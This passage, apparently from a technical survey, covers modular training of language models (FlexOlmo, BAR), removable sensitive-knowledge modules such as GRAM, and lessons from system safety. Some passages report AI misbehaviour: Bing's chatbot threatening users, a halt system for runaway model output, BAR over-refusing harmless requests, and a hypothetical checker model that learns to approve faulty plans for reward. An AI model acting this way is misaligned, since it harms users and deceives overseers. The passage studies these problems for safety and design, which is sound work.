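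Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, removed the joint training step, so that organisations that can't share data could still contribute to one model. The procedure has four steps:

1. A coordinator trains a public model on data that anyone may use and gives every data owner a copy.
2. Each owner builds a mixture of two experts, both starting as copies of the public model's feedforward blocks. The owner freezes one of them, along with the attention blocks, and trains the other on its private data.
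3. The owner also trains one row of numbers for the router, which determines when the router should choose its expert over the public one.
4. Each owner sends back its expert and its row. The coordinator puts the experts side by side and stacks the rows to make the full router.

Each owner trains its expert to work alongside the same frozen public model, which makes the experts more compatible even though no owner ever sees another's. In a trial with four experts, leaving out this coordination cut the average score from 46.7 to 38.8.

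The router gives expert i the score r_i · x, the inner product of that expert's row r_i and the token's vector x. Each owner's row starts as the average of numerical summaries of 1,000 of its documents, and training then adjusts it. The public row stays fixed. If each owner could adjust it, the experts' scores would be on different scales and the stacked router couldn't compare them.

A weakness remains because the maths owner trains its row only against the public expert, never against the code expert. Suppose x has two numbers, the first higher for mathematical text and the second higher for code, and the router picks only the highest-scoring expert. Let the public row be (1, 1), the maths row (2, 0) and the code row (0, 2).

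| Text | Public score | Maths score | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, x = (3, 1) | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| News report, x = (1.2, 0.9) | 2.1 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

The news report goes to the maths expert by a narrow margin, although it isn't mathematical. FlexOlmo therefore adds a negative bias to each owner's score during training. With a bias of −1, the maths scores become 5 and 1.4, so algebra still goes to the maths expert but the news report goes to the public one. Each owner's expert then receives only text that closely resembles its own data, and two owners' experts are less likely to receive the same text. Removing the bias lowered the average in the trial from 46.7 to 45.8.

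After assembly, the coordinator can also tune the router on public documents that resemble each owner's private ones. The owners have to pick these documents. In the trial, the tuning raised the average from 46.7 to 47.8.

### What FlexOlmo gained

For this test, Shi and colleagues simulated seven closed datasets instead of using private data from outside organisations. The datasets covered news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, maths and Reddit posts. The team trained a public model with 7 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens of general web text, and then trained each expert for 50 billion tokens.

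The paper reports an average relative gain of 41% over the public model on 31 tasks. Its listed averages rise from 42.4 to 52.4, a gain of about 24%, and it isn't clear where the higher figure comes from. The paper also reports a 10.1% gain over Branch-Train-Merge, the best earlier merging method in its tests, which is consistent with that method's listed average of 47.6. Much of the improvement over the public model came from subjects it had barely been trained on. The maths score rose from 8.2 to 48.5 and the code score from 1.1 to 17.2, while the average on nine general multiple-choice tests rose only from 68.7 to 70.8.

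The smaller trial, with the public expert and three others, compared more methods on 24 tasks.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Branch-Train-MiX, with its joint step on public data only | 40.0 |
| Branch-Train-Merge | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts on pooled data, same training compute | 46.3 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts on pooled data, twice the compute | 51.5 |

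The model in the last row used the same amount of data as FlexOlmo, so owners who could pool their data could gain another 3.7 points by doing twice the training. With the same compute, pooling had no advantage. Branch-Train-MiX was at a disadvantage because its usual joint step needs everyone's data, which the test didn't allow.

### Leaving the model, and what can leak from it

An owner opts out of FlexOlmo by having the coordinator delete the owner's expert and router row, without any retraining. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and scored about the same on unrelated tasks. A host could also switch experts on and off for different users, for instance by letting only a company's own engineers use the expert trained on the company's code. Modules meant to hold dangerous knowledge rely on the same idea.

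Deletion removes the data's effect because the data changed only the deleted weights. But if a news article also appears in the Reddit data, the Reddit expert may still have learned it. The optional tuning adjusts all the router's rows together, so strict removal would also mean discarding the tuned router and tuning it again without the departing owner. The owner also has to trust the host to delete every copy of the expert.

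Sharing an expert instead of the data can still reveal some of the data. Shi and colleagues gave three models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents from the maths dataset and had them continue the text, with ten attempts per document. They counted a document as extracted if any attempt was at least 90% similar to the original. The public model, which had never seen the maths data, reproduced 0.1% of the documents, probably because some openings have only one likely continuation. An ordinary model trained on the maths data reproduced 1.6%, and FlexOlmo with the maths expert reproduced 0.7%.

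An attacker could recover about 70 of the 10,000 documents from FlexOlmo, compared with 10 from a model that hadn't trained on them. Shi and colleagues think these rates are probably upper bounds for their datasets, because the maths data was small and the expert trained on it three times. But this was only one kind of attack. Someone with the weights could bypass the router and send every token to the maths expert, which might reveal more. A leak of 0.7% may be acceptable for maths web pages but not for patient records. For private data, they recommend differentially private training, which puts a mathematical limit on how much any single record can affect the weights.

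### BAR: separate post-training

In FlexOlmo, owners only continue a model's pretraining. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, extended the approach to post-training with a method called BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route). They started from an already post-trained assistant with 7 billion weights and added experts for maths, code, tool use and safety.

As in FlexOlmo, each expert trains alongside a frozen anchor in a two-expert mixture. The maths and code experts go through mid-training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, while the tool-use and safety experts go through only supervised fine-tuning. No expert goes through another domain's training stages, so later reinforcement learning on code can't erode what the safety expert has learned.

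FlexOlmo's rule of freezing everything except the new expert failed here. Learning to call tools involves new special tokens, whose weights are in the first and last layers, which all the experts share. The tool-use expert scored 46.4 on tool use with those layers unfrozen but 20.3 with them frozen, hardly better than the 19.6 of a model with no such training. In reinforcement learning on maths, the reward never rose when the shared layers were frozen. Morrison and colleagues suggest that pretraining mainly adds knowledge, which feedforward blocks can hold, while post-training changes broader behaviour, which requires changing the attention blocks too.

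BAR therefore unfreezes the shared layers in stages:

| Stage | Shared weights that train along with the expert |
|---|---|
| Mid-training | None |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The first and last layers |
| Reinforcement learning | All of them, including attention |

After this, the four experts' shared layers are no longer identical. BAR averages those layers and places the experts alongside the anchor. It then trains only the router, using 5% of the fine-tuning data, sampled from every domain. Averaging does little damage here because the shared layers haven't moved far apart. When the researchers instead averaged complete models that had each gone through mid-training, the result scored 6.5 overall and barely functioned.

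### How BAR compares with retraining

Morrison and colleagues compared BAR with two ordinary models trained on all the domains together. They repeated only post-training for the first model, and both mid-training and post-training for the second. Repeating mid-training requires the original pretraining checkpoint and all the data.

| Category | Initial model | BAR | Post-training repeated | Mid-training and post-training repeated |
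|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 28.5 | 28.4 | 28.6 | 27.0 |
| Reasoning | 29.8 | 30.8 | 31.3 | 31.8 |
| Chat | 48.9 | 38.7 | 43.9 | 43.2 |
| Maths | 23.6 | 56.2 | 48.7 | 55.9 |
| Code | 11.8 | 49.9 | 43.6 | 59.6 |
| Tool use | 25.3 | 45.6 | 45.3 | 45.9 |
| Safety | 51.3 | 94.0 | 92.8 | 90.4 |
| **Overall** | 31.3 | 49.1 | 47.8 | 50.5 |

BAR comes within 1.4 points of full retraining overall, but the overall score counts all seven categories equally. BAR lost about 10 points on chat, so a company whose customers mostly want conversation might reasonably prefer the model it started with. Both retrained models also lost points on chat, but only about half as many.

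The chat loss happened mostly before the experts were combined. Tested separately, the four finished experts scored between 38.1 and 42.5 on chat. Training them only on their own subjects would have made the loss much larger. The safety expert scored 19.8 on chat when trained on safety data alone, and 38.1 when the researchers mixed in general examples. Every BAR owner therefore has to include data from outside its domain, as Cohere's specialists did for Command A.

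The code gap also doesn't seem to come from merging. The code expert scored 50.4 by itself and BAR scored 49.9, while full retraining reached 59.6, possibly because the retrained model could learn about code from the other domains' data. BAR's maths expert improved on code from 11.8 to 22.1, which offers some support for this explanation. If it is right, keeping the weights separate prevented some useful transfer in BAR.

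One owner's choices can still affect the whole model. In a test of harmless requests that look suspicious, the initial model answered all of them acceptably, the safety expert 88.4% and BAR 88.0%. The model that repeated post-training answered 98.8% acceptably. This test counts toward the safety average, but BAR refused harmful requests more often on most of the other safety tests, so its extra caution is not visible in its higher average.

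### Replacing one expert

The most direct evidence that BAR's parts can change independently comes from an upgrade of its code expert. The researchers built BAR with a code expert trained on older data, then replaced it with one trained with newer data and reinforcement learning, keeping the other experts fixed. The code score rose from 33.4 to 49.9. Chat rose by 1.9 points, and no other category changed by more than 0.5 points. A similar upgrade to the maths expert raised maths by 13.0 points and changed every other category by 1.1 points or less.

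This upgrade involves much less of a trade-off than Cohere faced when it changed the share of one specialist. But the code team can't complete it alone. The new expert comes with its own version of the shared layers, so someone has to average those layers again and then retrain the router on examples from all the domains. This takes little computation, but whoever assembles the model needs a sample of every owner's fine-tuning data, which FlexOlmo never requires owners to provide.

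### The cost of updates and the cost of use

Suppose a developer adds four domains one at a time and releases a model after each. If it retrains on all the domains together with each addition, it has to repeat the training for every earlier domain.

| Domain added | Domains to train if everything is retrained | Domains to train with separate experts |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 1 | 1 |
| Code | 2 | 1 |
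| Tool use | 3 | 1 |
| Safety | 4 | 1 |
| **Total** | **10** | **4** |

For n domains, the totals are n(n + 1)/2 and n, so ten domains would take 55 domain-trainings the first way and 10 the second. This count assumes that every domain takes the same amount of compute to train. BAR takes somewhat more per domain because each expert trains beside an anchor and every release needs a new round of router training.

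The saving also depends on the developer adding domains one by one. If it adds all four at once, both approaches take four domain-trainings. The saving lasts only until the developer upgrades the anchor, which Morrison and colleagues say currently requires retraining every expert. A developer that replaces its base model every few months, after one or two updates, would save little.

However, the finished model is larger. With eight experts, FlexOlmo grew from 7 billion weights to 37 billion, of which 20 billion are active for any token. Those figures imply about 4.3 billion weights per expert and 2.7 billion shared weights. BAR uses the same kind of base model, so its five experts would bring it to about 24 billion weights. That is more than three times as many as a retrained 7-billion-weight model that scores slightly higher.

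Ordinary mixtures of experts need less computation to run because they activate only a few experts per token. BAR can't do this well yet. Its overall score fell from 48.2 with four of its five experts active to 36.8 with three, and its maths score fell from 55.1 to 19.5. In a test of FlexOlmo's method on a stronger base model, the model with added maths and code experts averaged 52.8, compared with 49.8 for an ordinary model with the same training budget, but it needed 2.5 times as much computation to run. A developer trains once per update but runs the extra computation on every token, so separate experts make most sense for a model that changes often and has relatively few users.

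### Which methods pass the tests of a real division

The methods do very differently on the three tests of a real division.

| Method | Change without work for others | Remove the data and their effects | Other parts keep working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixture of experts | No | No | No |
| EMO | Partly | No | Partly |
| DEMix | Mostly, for a newly added expert | Partly | Mostly |
| Branch-Train-Merge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
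| Branch-Train-MiX | Only before joint training | Only before joint training | Only before joint training |
| FlexOlmo | Yes, without router tuning | Yes, if no one else holds the same data | Mostly |
| BAR | Mostly | Only by assembling the model again | Mostly |

EMO partly qualifies because Wang, Bhagia and Min fine-tuned a group of 32 experts separately, and the full model improved when they put the group back. It improved less than the group had by itself, and they describe the test as preliminary.

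Deleting BAR's code expert wouldn't be enough to remove the code data, because code training also changed the attention blocks that went into the average. The developer would also have to average the remaining experts' shared layers and retrain the router, so it needs to keep each expert's separately trained version after the merge. The researchers didn't test removal directly, but they built BAR one expert at a time. The version without the safety expert scored 74.9 on safety, compared with 94.0 for the complete model, and the two scored about the same on maths and code. A developer that removed the safety expert in this way could expect a similar result.

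The third column is less certain than the others. FlexOlmo and BAR both report results mostly by subject, and neither includes tests designed to need two owners' new skills at once, the kind of task on which distilled specialists did poorly. A single owner's mistake can also misdirect FlexOlmo's router. The router's scores depend on the size of the numbers in each row, so if the maths owner in the earlier example supplied (4, 0) instead of (2, 0), the maths expert's score for the news report would rise from 2.4 to 4.8. Even with the bias, the router would send the maths expert text that belonged to the public expert, and the coordinator would have to notice and correct the row.

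## Can sensitive knowledge be confined to a part that can be removed?

FlexOlmo can drop an owner's data because that data changed only the owner's expert. The developer of an ordinary model has no such expert to delete if they discover stolen medical records in the training data, or decide that the public shouldn't have access to what the model learned from virology papers. By then, the records and papers have influenced weights that the rest of the model depends on. Some recent methods therefore control which weights each kind of text can change during training, so that the developer can delete those weights later.

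### Why a developer can't undo training

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, explain why a record's influence can't simply be subtracted from a trained model. Each training step starts from the weights the earlier steps produced, so a record used in step 1,000 affects every later step. Reversing the update from step 1,000 would leave those later effects in place. Training also involves randomness, so two runs on the same data give different weights, and comparing models trained with and without the record wouldn't isolate its contribution either.

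Under a strict standard for deleting a training record, the developer must end up with a model that training without that record could equally well have produced. Retraining from scratch without the record meets this standard, but it can take weeks for a large model.

Unlearning methods, which take less compute, adjust the finished model so that it does worse on the unwanted material. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, describe two common failures. The model often loses related knowledge too, and the unwanted knowledge can come back with further training, or even when someone stores the weights at lower precision. When they used two such methods to remove one Wikipedia article, the model lost facts from similar articles about as fast as it lost facts from the target article.

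### Sharded training

Bourtoule and colleagues' own method is SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. It limits how much of the system any record can affect:

1. The developer divides the data into shards, for example 20, and trains a separate model on each.
2. Each model receives its shard in slices, for example 50, and the developer saves the weights before adding each slice.
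3. To answer a question, all 20 models vote.
4. If someone withdraws a record in slice 40 of shard 7, the developer reloads that shard's model as it was before slice 40, deletes the record and repeats the training from there. The other 19 models never saw the record.

With these numbers of shards and slices, deleting 8 records from a set of purchase data was 4.63 times as fast as retraining, and accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. The method did much worse on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Deleting 39 records was only 1.36 times as fast as retraining, and the share of photographs with the right label among the system's top five guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points. If 39 requests fall at random on 20 shards, they affect about 17 of them, which helps explain the small speedup. Accuracy fell because each model trained on only a twentieth of the data. Starting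 every model from one that has already trained on other data reduces this loss, but the method can't delete the data used to train that starting model.

This approach suits language models poorly. They need very large amounts of varied text, so 20 models each trained on a twentieth of it would all be weaker. The models also can't vote on a paragraph as they can on a label. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) needed new ways to combine the models' outputs for most of its tasks, including generating data. A developer could average the models' predictions for each token, as Branch-Train-Merge does, but would then have to run 20 models to write one answer. Researchers still use SISA for image classifiers, as in *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026).

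### Gradient routing

Gradient routing keeps a single model but limits which of its weights can learn from which examples. In its simplest form, it multiplies the gradient in the ordinary training step by a mask:

θ′ = θ − η (m ⊙ g)

Here the mask m is a list of numbers, usually zeros and ones, that depends on the example, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. In the earlier two-weight model, with a gradient of (3, 1) and a learning rate of 0.01, an ordinary step lowers the weights by 0.03 and 0.01. If virology examples have the mask (0, 1), the step lowers only the second weight, although the model still uses both weights to predict virology text.

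Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, apply the mask slightly differently, blocking the training signal as it passes backwards through chosen layers. In one experiment, they trained a model with 303 million weights and sent everything it learned from predicting the word "California" to one position in the list of numbers that passes between layers. Afterwards, the words most strongly associated with that position also included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had never routed.

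Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption, and it is the main reason to prefer routing to filtering out the unwanted text before training. It probably happens because an unlabelled virology paper also activates the neurons that already respond strongly to virology. The gradient for a weight is larger when the neuron feeding it is more active, so much of the learning from that paper happens in the weights those neurons feed. In a test on a model with 28 million weights, the researchers tried to remove what it had learned from children's stories about forests and trees. When they had labelled only some of those stories, routing removed more than filtering did, because filtering left the unlabelled stories in the training data.

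### Selective gradient masking

Labels for sensitive text are expensive and often wrong. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the hazardous text, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Using it as a filter removed over 8% of the training data. The paper's method, selective gradient masking, lets a developer leave doubtful documents unlabelled. It reserves some neurons and attention heads for the sensitive subject and applies different rules to three kinds of data.

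| Data | Active during prediction | Reserved weights learn | Other weights learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled sensitive | All weights | Yes | No |
| Labelled harmless | All except the reserved weights | No | Yes |
| Unlabelled | All weights | Yes | Yes |

Switching off the reserved weights when training on harmless text teaches the rest of the model to work without them. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. Unlabelled sensitive text can change any weight, but it mostly changes the reserved ones. Shilov and colleagues measured this in models trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the subject to remove. Less Spanish leaked into the other weights as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million weights, though even the largest model is tiny by current standards.

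They then trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and removed its biology knowledge. For the same performance on other subjects, masking removed more biology knowledge than either of two filters. One filter discarded only biology articles, and the other also discarded medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Masking took about 6% more computation to learn general knowledge equally well.

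### How GRAM works

These experiments each produced one removable part. Gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, gives each category of knowledge its own removable module. The aim is access control by capability: a vetted virology laboratory could use a model with the virology module switched on, while everyone else uses the same model with it off. Researchers at AE Studio, a consulting and research company, developed it with Anthropic. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, train it from random weights as follows:

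1. The developer adds a small group of extra neurons for each sensitive category to the feedforward block of every layer. The ordinary block, called the core, is always active.
2. For a batch of general text, the core makes the predictions and learns from them. Some of the time, a randomly chosen module also takes part and learns, so that the model handles general text well whichever modules are on.
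3. For a batch of virology text, the core and the virology module make the predictions together. The virology module always learns from the batch. The core and the other shared weights learn from it only some of the time.
4. When someone uses the model, the developer keeps the modules that person may use and switches off or deletes the rest.

In GRAM, the label on the data determines which module is active during training, and the developer decides after training. Unlike a mixture of experts, GRAM has no learned router.

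Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general weights as frozen whenever the model trains on virology, but in the main experiment each virology batch had a 50% chance of updating them. Some of what the model learned from the virology papers therefore stays in the general weights after the module is removed. GRAM can withhold a capability, but it doesn't meet Bourtoule and colleagues' standard for deleting data.

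A test on children's stories measured how this leakage affects performance. When the core never learned from the sensitive topics, the model scored 0.90 on general stories, 0.88 on topics whose modules stayed on and 0.69 on removed topics. When the core always learned from them, the scores were 0.97, 1.04 and 0.89. All three scores rose, including the one for removed topics, which was meant to stay low. A team responsible for general quality would therefore want the core to learn more from sensitive topics than a team responsible for restricting virology would.

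### The compute ratio

Those scores are compute ratios. To calculate them, the researchers train an ordinary baseline model on all the data and record its loss on each subject during training. Another model's compute ratio for a subject is the fraction of its training the baseline had completed when it reached the same loss as that model. Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps and reaches a virology loss of 2.2 at step 6,000. A model with a virology loss of 2.2 then has a compute ratio of 0.6 for virology.

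A ratio of 0.6 doesn't mean the model knows 60% as much virology. Loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later, so the remaining 40% of training might have lowered the loss only a little. And because the ratio measures how well a model predicts text, it doesn't directly show whether someone could use the model to plan an experiment.

### Children's stories

The smallest test used about 2 million generated stories on 48 topics. Roland and colleagues gave four topics, including alien encounters and cultural traditions, their own modules in a model with 26 million weights. They compared GRAM with several alternatives:

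- Filtering trains a new model from scratch for each permitted set of topics.
- LoRA adapters, one per topic, add the four topics to a frozen model that never saw them.
- MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the removed topics.
- DEMix gives every domain its own equally large expert, as described earlier.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed (lower is better) |
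|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

The filtered models scored 0.78 on topics they had never trained on, because a story about aliens uses mostly the same language as any other children's story. So GRAM's 0.77 is about as low as one could expect without damaging the rest of the model. DEMix scored lower on the removed topics only because it did poorly on all topics. It has no large shared block, so each expert had to learn basic language from its own small share of the stories.

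GRAM also worked with 20 topics in separate modules instead of four. The scores for general stories and kept topics stayed about the same, while the score for removed topics rose slightly.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

Roland and colleagues trained a larger model, with 800 million weights, on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens from each of four sensitive domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. They processed the general scientific papers the same way as the sensitive ones, so that a high score on virology would reflect knowledge of virology rather than familiarity with the layout of papers.

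GRAM's results were close to those of filtering on general text, on the domains it kept and on the domains it removed. GRAM needed only one training run to produce five versions of the model, while filtering needed five. MaxEnt appeared to remove the model's capability in the target domains, but a little further training on them restored most of it. GRAM and filtering were both much more resistant to this retraining.

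The researchers labelled whole datasets, not individual documents, so filtering removed the virology papers but left any virology in the educational web text. Both the filtered models and GRAM's core trained on that text, which almost certainly includes some virology. GRAM's similar results to filtering therefore show that it could isolate the virology papers, but not that its core knew no virology.

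LoRA adapters did about as well as GRAM in this test. An abstract of *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that describes models of up to 2 billion weights says GRAM preserved capabilities better than LoRA, but the full paper claims an advantage only when several modules were on at once. With all four modules on, GRAM did as well on virology as with the virology module alone, even though it had never trained with all four together. Combining several LoRA adapters generally made performance worse. One training run with four GRAM modules therefore gives 16 usable combinations.

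These scores don't measure LoRA's advantage for separate ownership. A virology team can train an adapter after the main model is finished, without changing the shared weights, and deleting the adapter removes everything the model learned from that team's data. With GRAM, every team's data has to be labeled and included in the same pretraining run, and some of it also changes the core. GRAM lets a developer control who can use each capability, but it doesn't let the teams work independently.

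### When half the labels are missing

Roland and colleagues also removed the labels from half of the training data for a model with 400 million weights. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled half as general text, so the core learned from any virology in it. GRAM let the core and every module learn from the unlabelled half. With all the modules removed, GRAM's compute ratio on the sensitive domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. GRAM's ratio on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

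This result is the strongest argument for GRAM over filtering, because real training data never comes with complete labels. Roland and colleagues attribute it to absorption but haven't tested that explanation directly. They also had to make the modules much smaller for GRAM to work well. The missing labels were probably easier to handle than real labeling mistakes would be. A classifier is most likely to miss unusual documents, such as a virology protocol in the middle of a forum discussion, and those may activate the virology module less than an ordinary paper would. Roland and colleagues list such non-random errors as an open question.

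### Larger models

The researchers repeated the experiment at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, with more training data for larger models. With GRAM, LoRA and filtering, performance on general text stayed close to the baseline, while the compute ratio for removed domains fell as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model's progress on virology papers comes mostly from learning general language, which it can get from any text. A large baseline model also learns a lot of virology, so a model without virology data falls further behind it.

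The larger restricted models were still better at the removed topics than the smaller ones, even though the compute ratio fell. The ratio compares each restricted model with an ordinary model of the same size, and the ordinary models improve faster with size. A developer worried about what someone can do with the model needs an absolute limit on its ability, which the compute ratio can't provide.

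The evidence is also thinner for the largest models. The researchers trained only one model per method at 2 billion and 5 billion weights, and GRAM's score on retained virology at 5 billion was suspiciously high. They attribute this to a change in how they combined gradients. Training software often adds up gradients from several small batches before it updates the weights, and in the smaller runs this mixed general text into the modules' updates. To compensate, the researchers sampled the sensitive data three or four times as often as normal. They fixed the mixing for the largest model but kept the extra sampling. In a check on a model with 200 million weights, the fix alone raised the score on retained domains from 0.75 to 1.11, so small details of the training software can greatly affect scores.

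### What stands between GRAM and a product

Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and says it may never do so. Roland and colleagues warn that it would complicate a production training pipeline, and nobody has worked out how to fine-tune a GRAM model to follow instructions. Fine-tuning could be a serious obstacle because Morrison and colleagues found with BAR that post-training had to change shared layers as well as experts, and similar changes to GRAM's core could weaken the separation. A more basic problem, which also affects filtering, is that some sensitive knowledge may be inseparable from useful knowledge. For example, making a vaccine requires some of the same virology as making a weapon.

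GRAM could also matter for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because a developer could delete the sensitive modules before releasing the weights. Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open-weight models mentions this research as a possibly promising way to make them safer. AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition* is far more confident and promotes an op-ed that puts GRAM at the centre of a national strategy for such models. That goes well beyond the results, which come from research models that have at most 5 billion weights and have not been trained to follow instructions.

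In the LessWrong discussion of Roland and colleagues' work, a reader asked whether GRAM would still help once models could infer the missing knowledge or learn it from documents a user supplies. A reply argued that the developer of a closed model could monitor what users supply, and that making an attacker provide the virology is no worse than giving it to them. This defence is reasonable for a model that runs on its developer's servers, but weaker for an open-weight model, because nobody monitors what users supply to it.

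### Millions of small sources

GRAM's modules suit a few broad subjects, but a newspaper might want a single article removed, and giving every article its own module would make the model enormous. NULLs, short for natively unlearnable language models, instead give each source its own combination of neurons from a shared pool. Ghosal and colleagues trained one with a billion weights on Wikipedia, treating each of about 6 million articles as a separate source. Each layer's feedforward block had 500 shared neurons, which were always active, and a pool of 8,000 "sink" neurons. A pseudo-random number generator used each article's title to select the 100 sink neurons that were active while the model trained on that article.

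The shared neurons can also learn an article's facts, but they train on every article, so updates from other articles keep disturbing a fact that appears in only one. The article's sink neurons get far less interference and learn the fact first. This leaves little error for the shared neurons to correct, and any trace of the fact in them fades. When a fact appears in many articles, those articles keep reinforcing it in the shared neurons.

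To test removal, Ghosal and colleagues switched off an article's sink neurons and used those of the most similar article instead. The model mostly lost facts that appeared only in the removed article but kept those that also appeared elsewhere. It closely matched a model retrained without the article. NULLs did about as well as an ordinary model on general language benchmarks. However, the researchers already knew which article each question came from. A working product would have to identify the article before it could switch on the right neurons.

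Permanent deletion is harder because the articles share the pool. If 6 million articles use 100 of 8,000 neurons each, about 75,000 articles share each sink neuron. Setting one article's neurons to zero would disable only one or two of any other article's 100, but after 80 such deletions, about 63% of the pool would be disabled. A developer could avoid this damage by blocking the article's combination of neurons instead of zeroing them, but the article's information would remain in the weights. Anyone with a copy of the model and its number generator could reactivate it by entering the title.

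## Does dividing a system make it safer?

Dividing a system helps with hazards that are mostly in one part, because a team can find that part, test it, and replace it or turn it off. For example, a developer can remove such a hazard by switching off a GRAM module. Division helps much less with hazards that come from the way parts work together, and it can make them easier to miss because each owner mainly checks its own part.

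### Perrow on complexity and coupling

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow made an influential argument about why some systems have accidents that better parts can't prevent. He classified systems by their interactions and their coupling. Interactions are linear if parts affect each other in an expected order that operators can follow, and complex if parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see. Coupling is tight if trouble in one part quickly forces changes in others, and loose if there is enough slack for people to step in or find a substitute.

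| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams | Nuclear plants |
| **Loose coupling** | Post offices | Universities |

In a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, small failures can combine faster than operators can work out what is happening. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, even if they are rare.

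A language model's weights interact in complex ways, and an agent that takes many actions a minute leaves people little time to intervene. Division could help with both problems. Narrow interfaces limit which parts can affect each other, and stops between stages give people time to check for problems. Microsoft used a simple form of this in 2023, when it limited conversations with its Bing chatbot to five turns after long ones had led it to threaten some users. The limit kept strange replies from building on each other, and it worked without anyone having to understand what caused them. On a larger scale, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release.

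Perrow also saw a conflict over who should be in charge. Complex interactions require people close to the problem who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires central control and immediate obedience. Giving each component an owner meets the first need. But if an agent is misusing several components at once, someone has to be able to stop it everywhere. OpenAI built Control Room for this. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) that Control Room can halt further model output in research work within 35 seconds of a stop command. It is part of the shared inference infrastructure, so it doesn't depend on each research team building its own control.

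### Many bounded services instead of one agent

Many arguments about AI risk concern a single agent with wide abilities and long-term goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that developers could divide the same range of abilities among many services, each with a defined task and limited resources. He called this model Comprehensive AI Services. One service might design bridges, another might check them, and people would choose among the designs. Services could also develop new services.

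Narrow services are easier to test because testers know what kind of output to expect. A chess engine that can output only legal moves, for example, doesn't need to be tested for bad medical advice. Dividing a system can also greatly reduce the number of tests needed. If three services each face 10 relevant kinds of situation, 30 tests cover them separately, while a system in which all three interact has 1,000 combinations. But the 30 tests are enough only if the services don't interact.

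Separately owned services will often interact, because customers want finished work. A company could connect a planning service, a search service and a coding service with a short program that keeps passing results between them until they reach a goal. Each service would still be bounded, but the combination would behave much like the general agent that Drexler hoped to avoid. Limits on resources have the same weakness. A thousand services with an hour of computing time each have a thousand hours between them if they can share results. Drexler gives a good reason to think that developers don't need a general agent, but someone could still assemble one.

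Training can also blur the services' roles. Suppose a developer trains a planner and a checker together and rewards both whenever a plan goes ahead and appears to succeed. The checker gets more reward by approving plans, including bad ones whose faults the reward doesn't detect. It may gradually stop objecting, even though its interface and owner haven't changed. Training the checker separately, with a reward for finding faults, avoids this. Using one model for both roles with different prompts brings back part of the problem, since a model that can't recognise a fault when planning probably can't recognise it when checking either.

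### Safe parts and unsafe systems

Nancy Leveson, who studies the safety of engineered systems, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of the whole system and that reliable parts don't guarantee it. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators thought the most likely cause was a brief false signal from sensors in the landing legs as the legs unfolded. The software registered the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines while the lander was still in the air. Neither the sensors nor the software had broken. Engineers knew that unfolding legs could produce such signals, and the software followed its written requirements.

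OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o was a similar case, because each change had looked good when tested alone. Division can still help, even if Leveson's argument is right. If parts can affect each other only through a few known interfaces, analysts have fewer interactions to examine. But they still need to examine those interactions, even after every owner has approved their own part.

For this reason, safety cases start from the whole system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A classifier's owner can provide evidence about how often the classifier misses harmful requests, but whether that rate is acceptable depends on what the model can do, who can use it and which other safeguards are present.

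### Promises that depend on conditions

Engineers use assume-guarantee reasoning to combine evidence about separate components. Each owner states an assumption about the component's inputs and a guarantee about its outputs that must hold only when the assumption does. Someone then checks that each component's assumption follows from the guarantees of the components that feed it.

Take an assistant that answers employees' questions from company documents. Its interface rejects any question longer than 200 tokens.

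| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Search tool | The question has at most 200 tokens | It returns at most 5 passages of at most 1,000 tokens each |
| Prompt builder | The question has at most 200 tokens and the passages at most 5,000 in total | The prompt has at most 6,000 tokens |
| Model server | The prompt has at most 8,000 tokens | The model receives the whole prompt |

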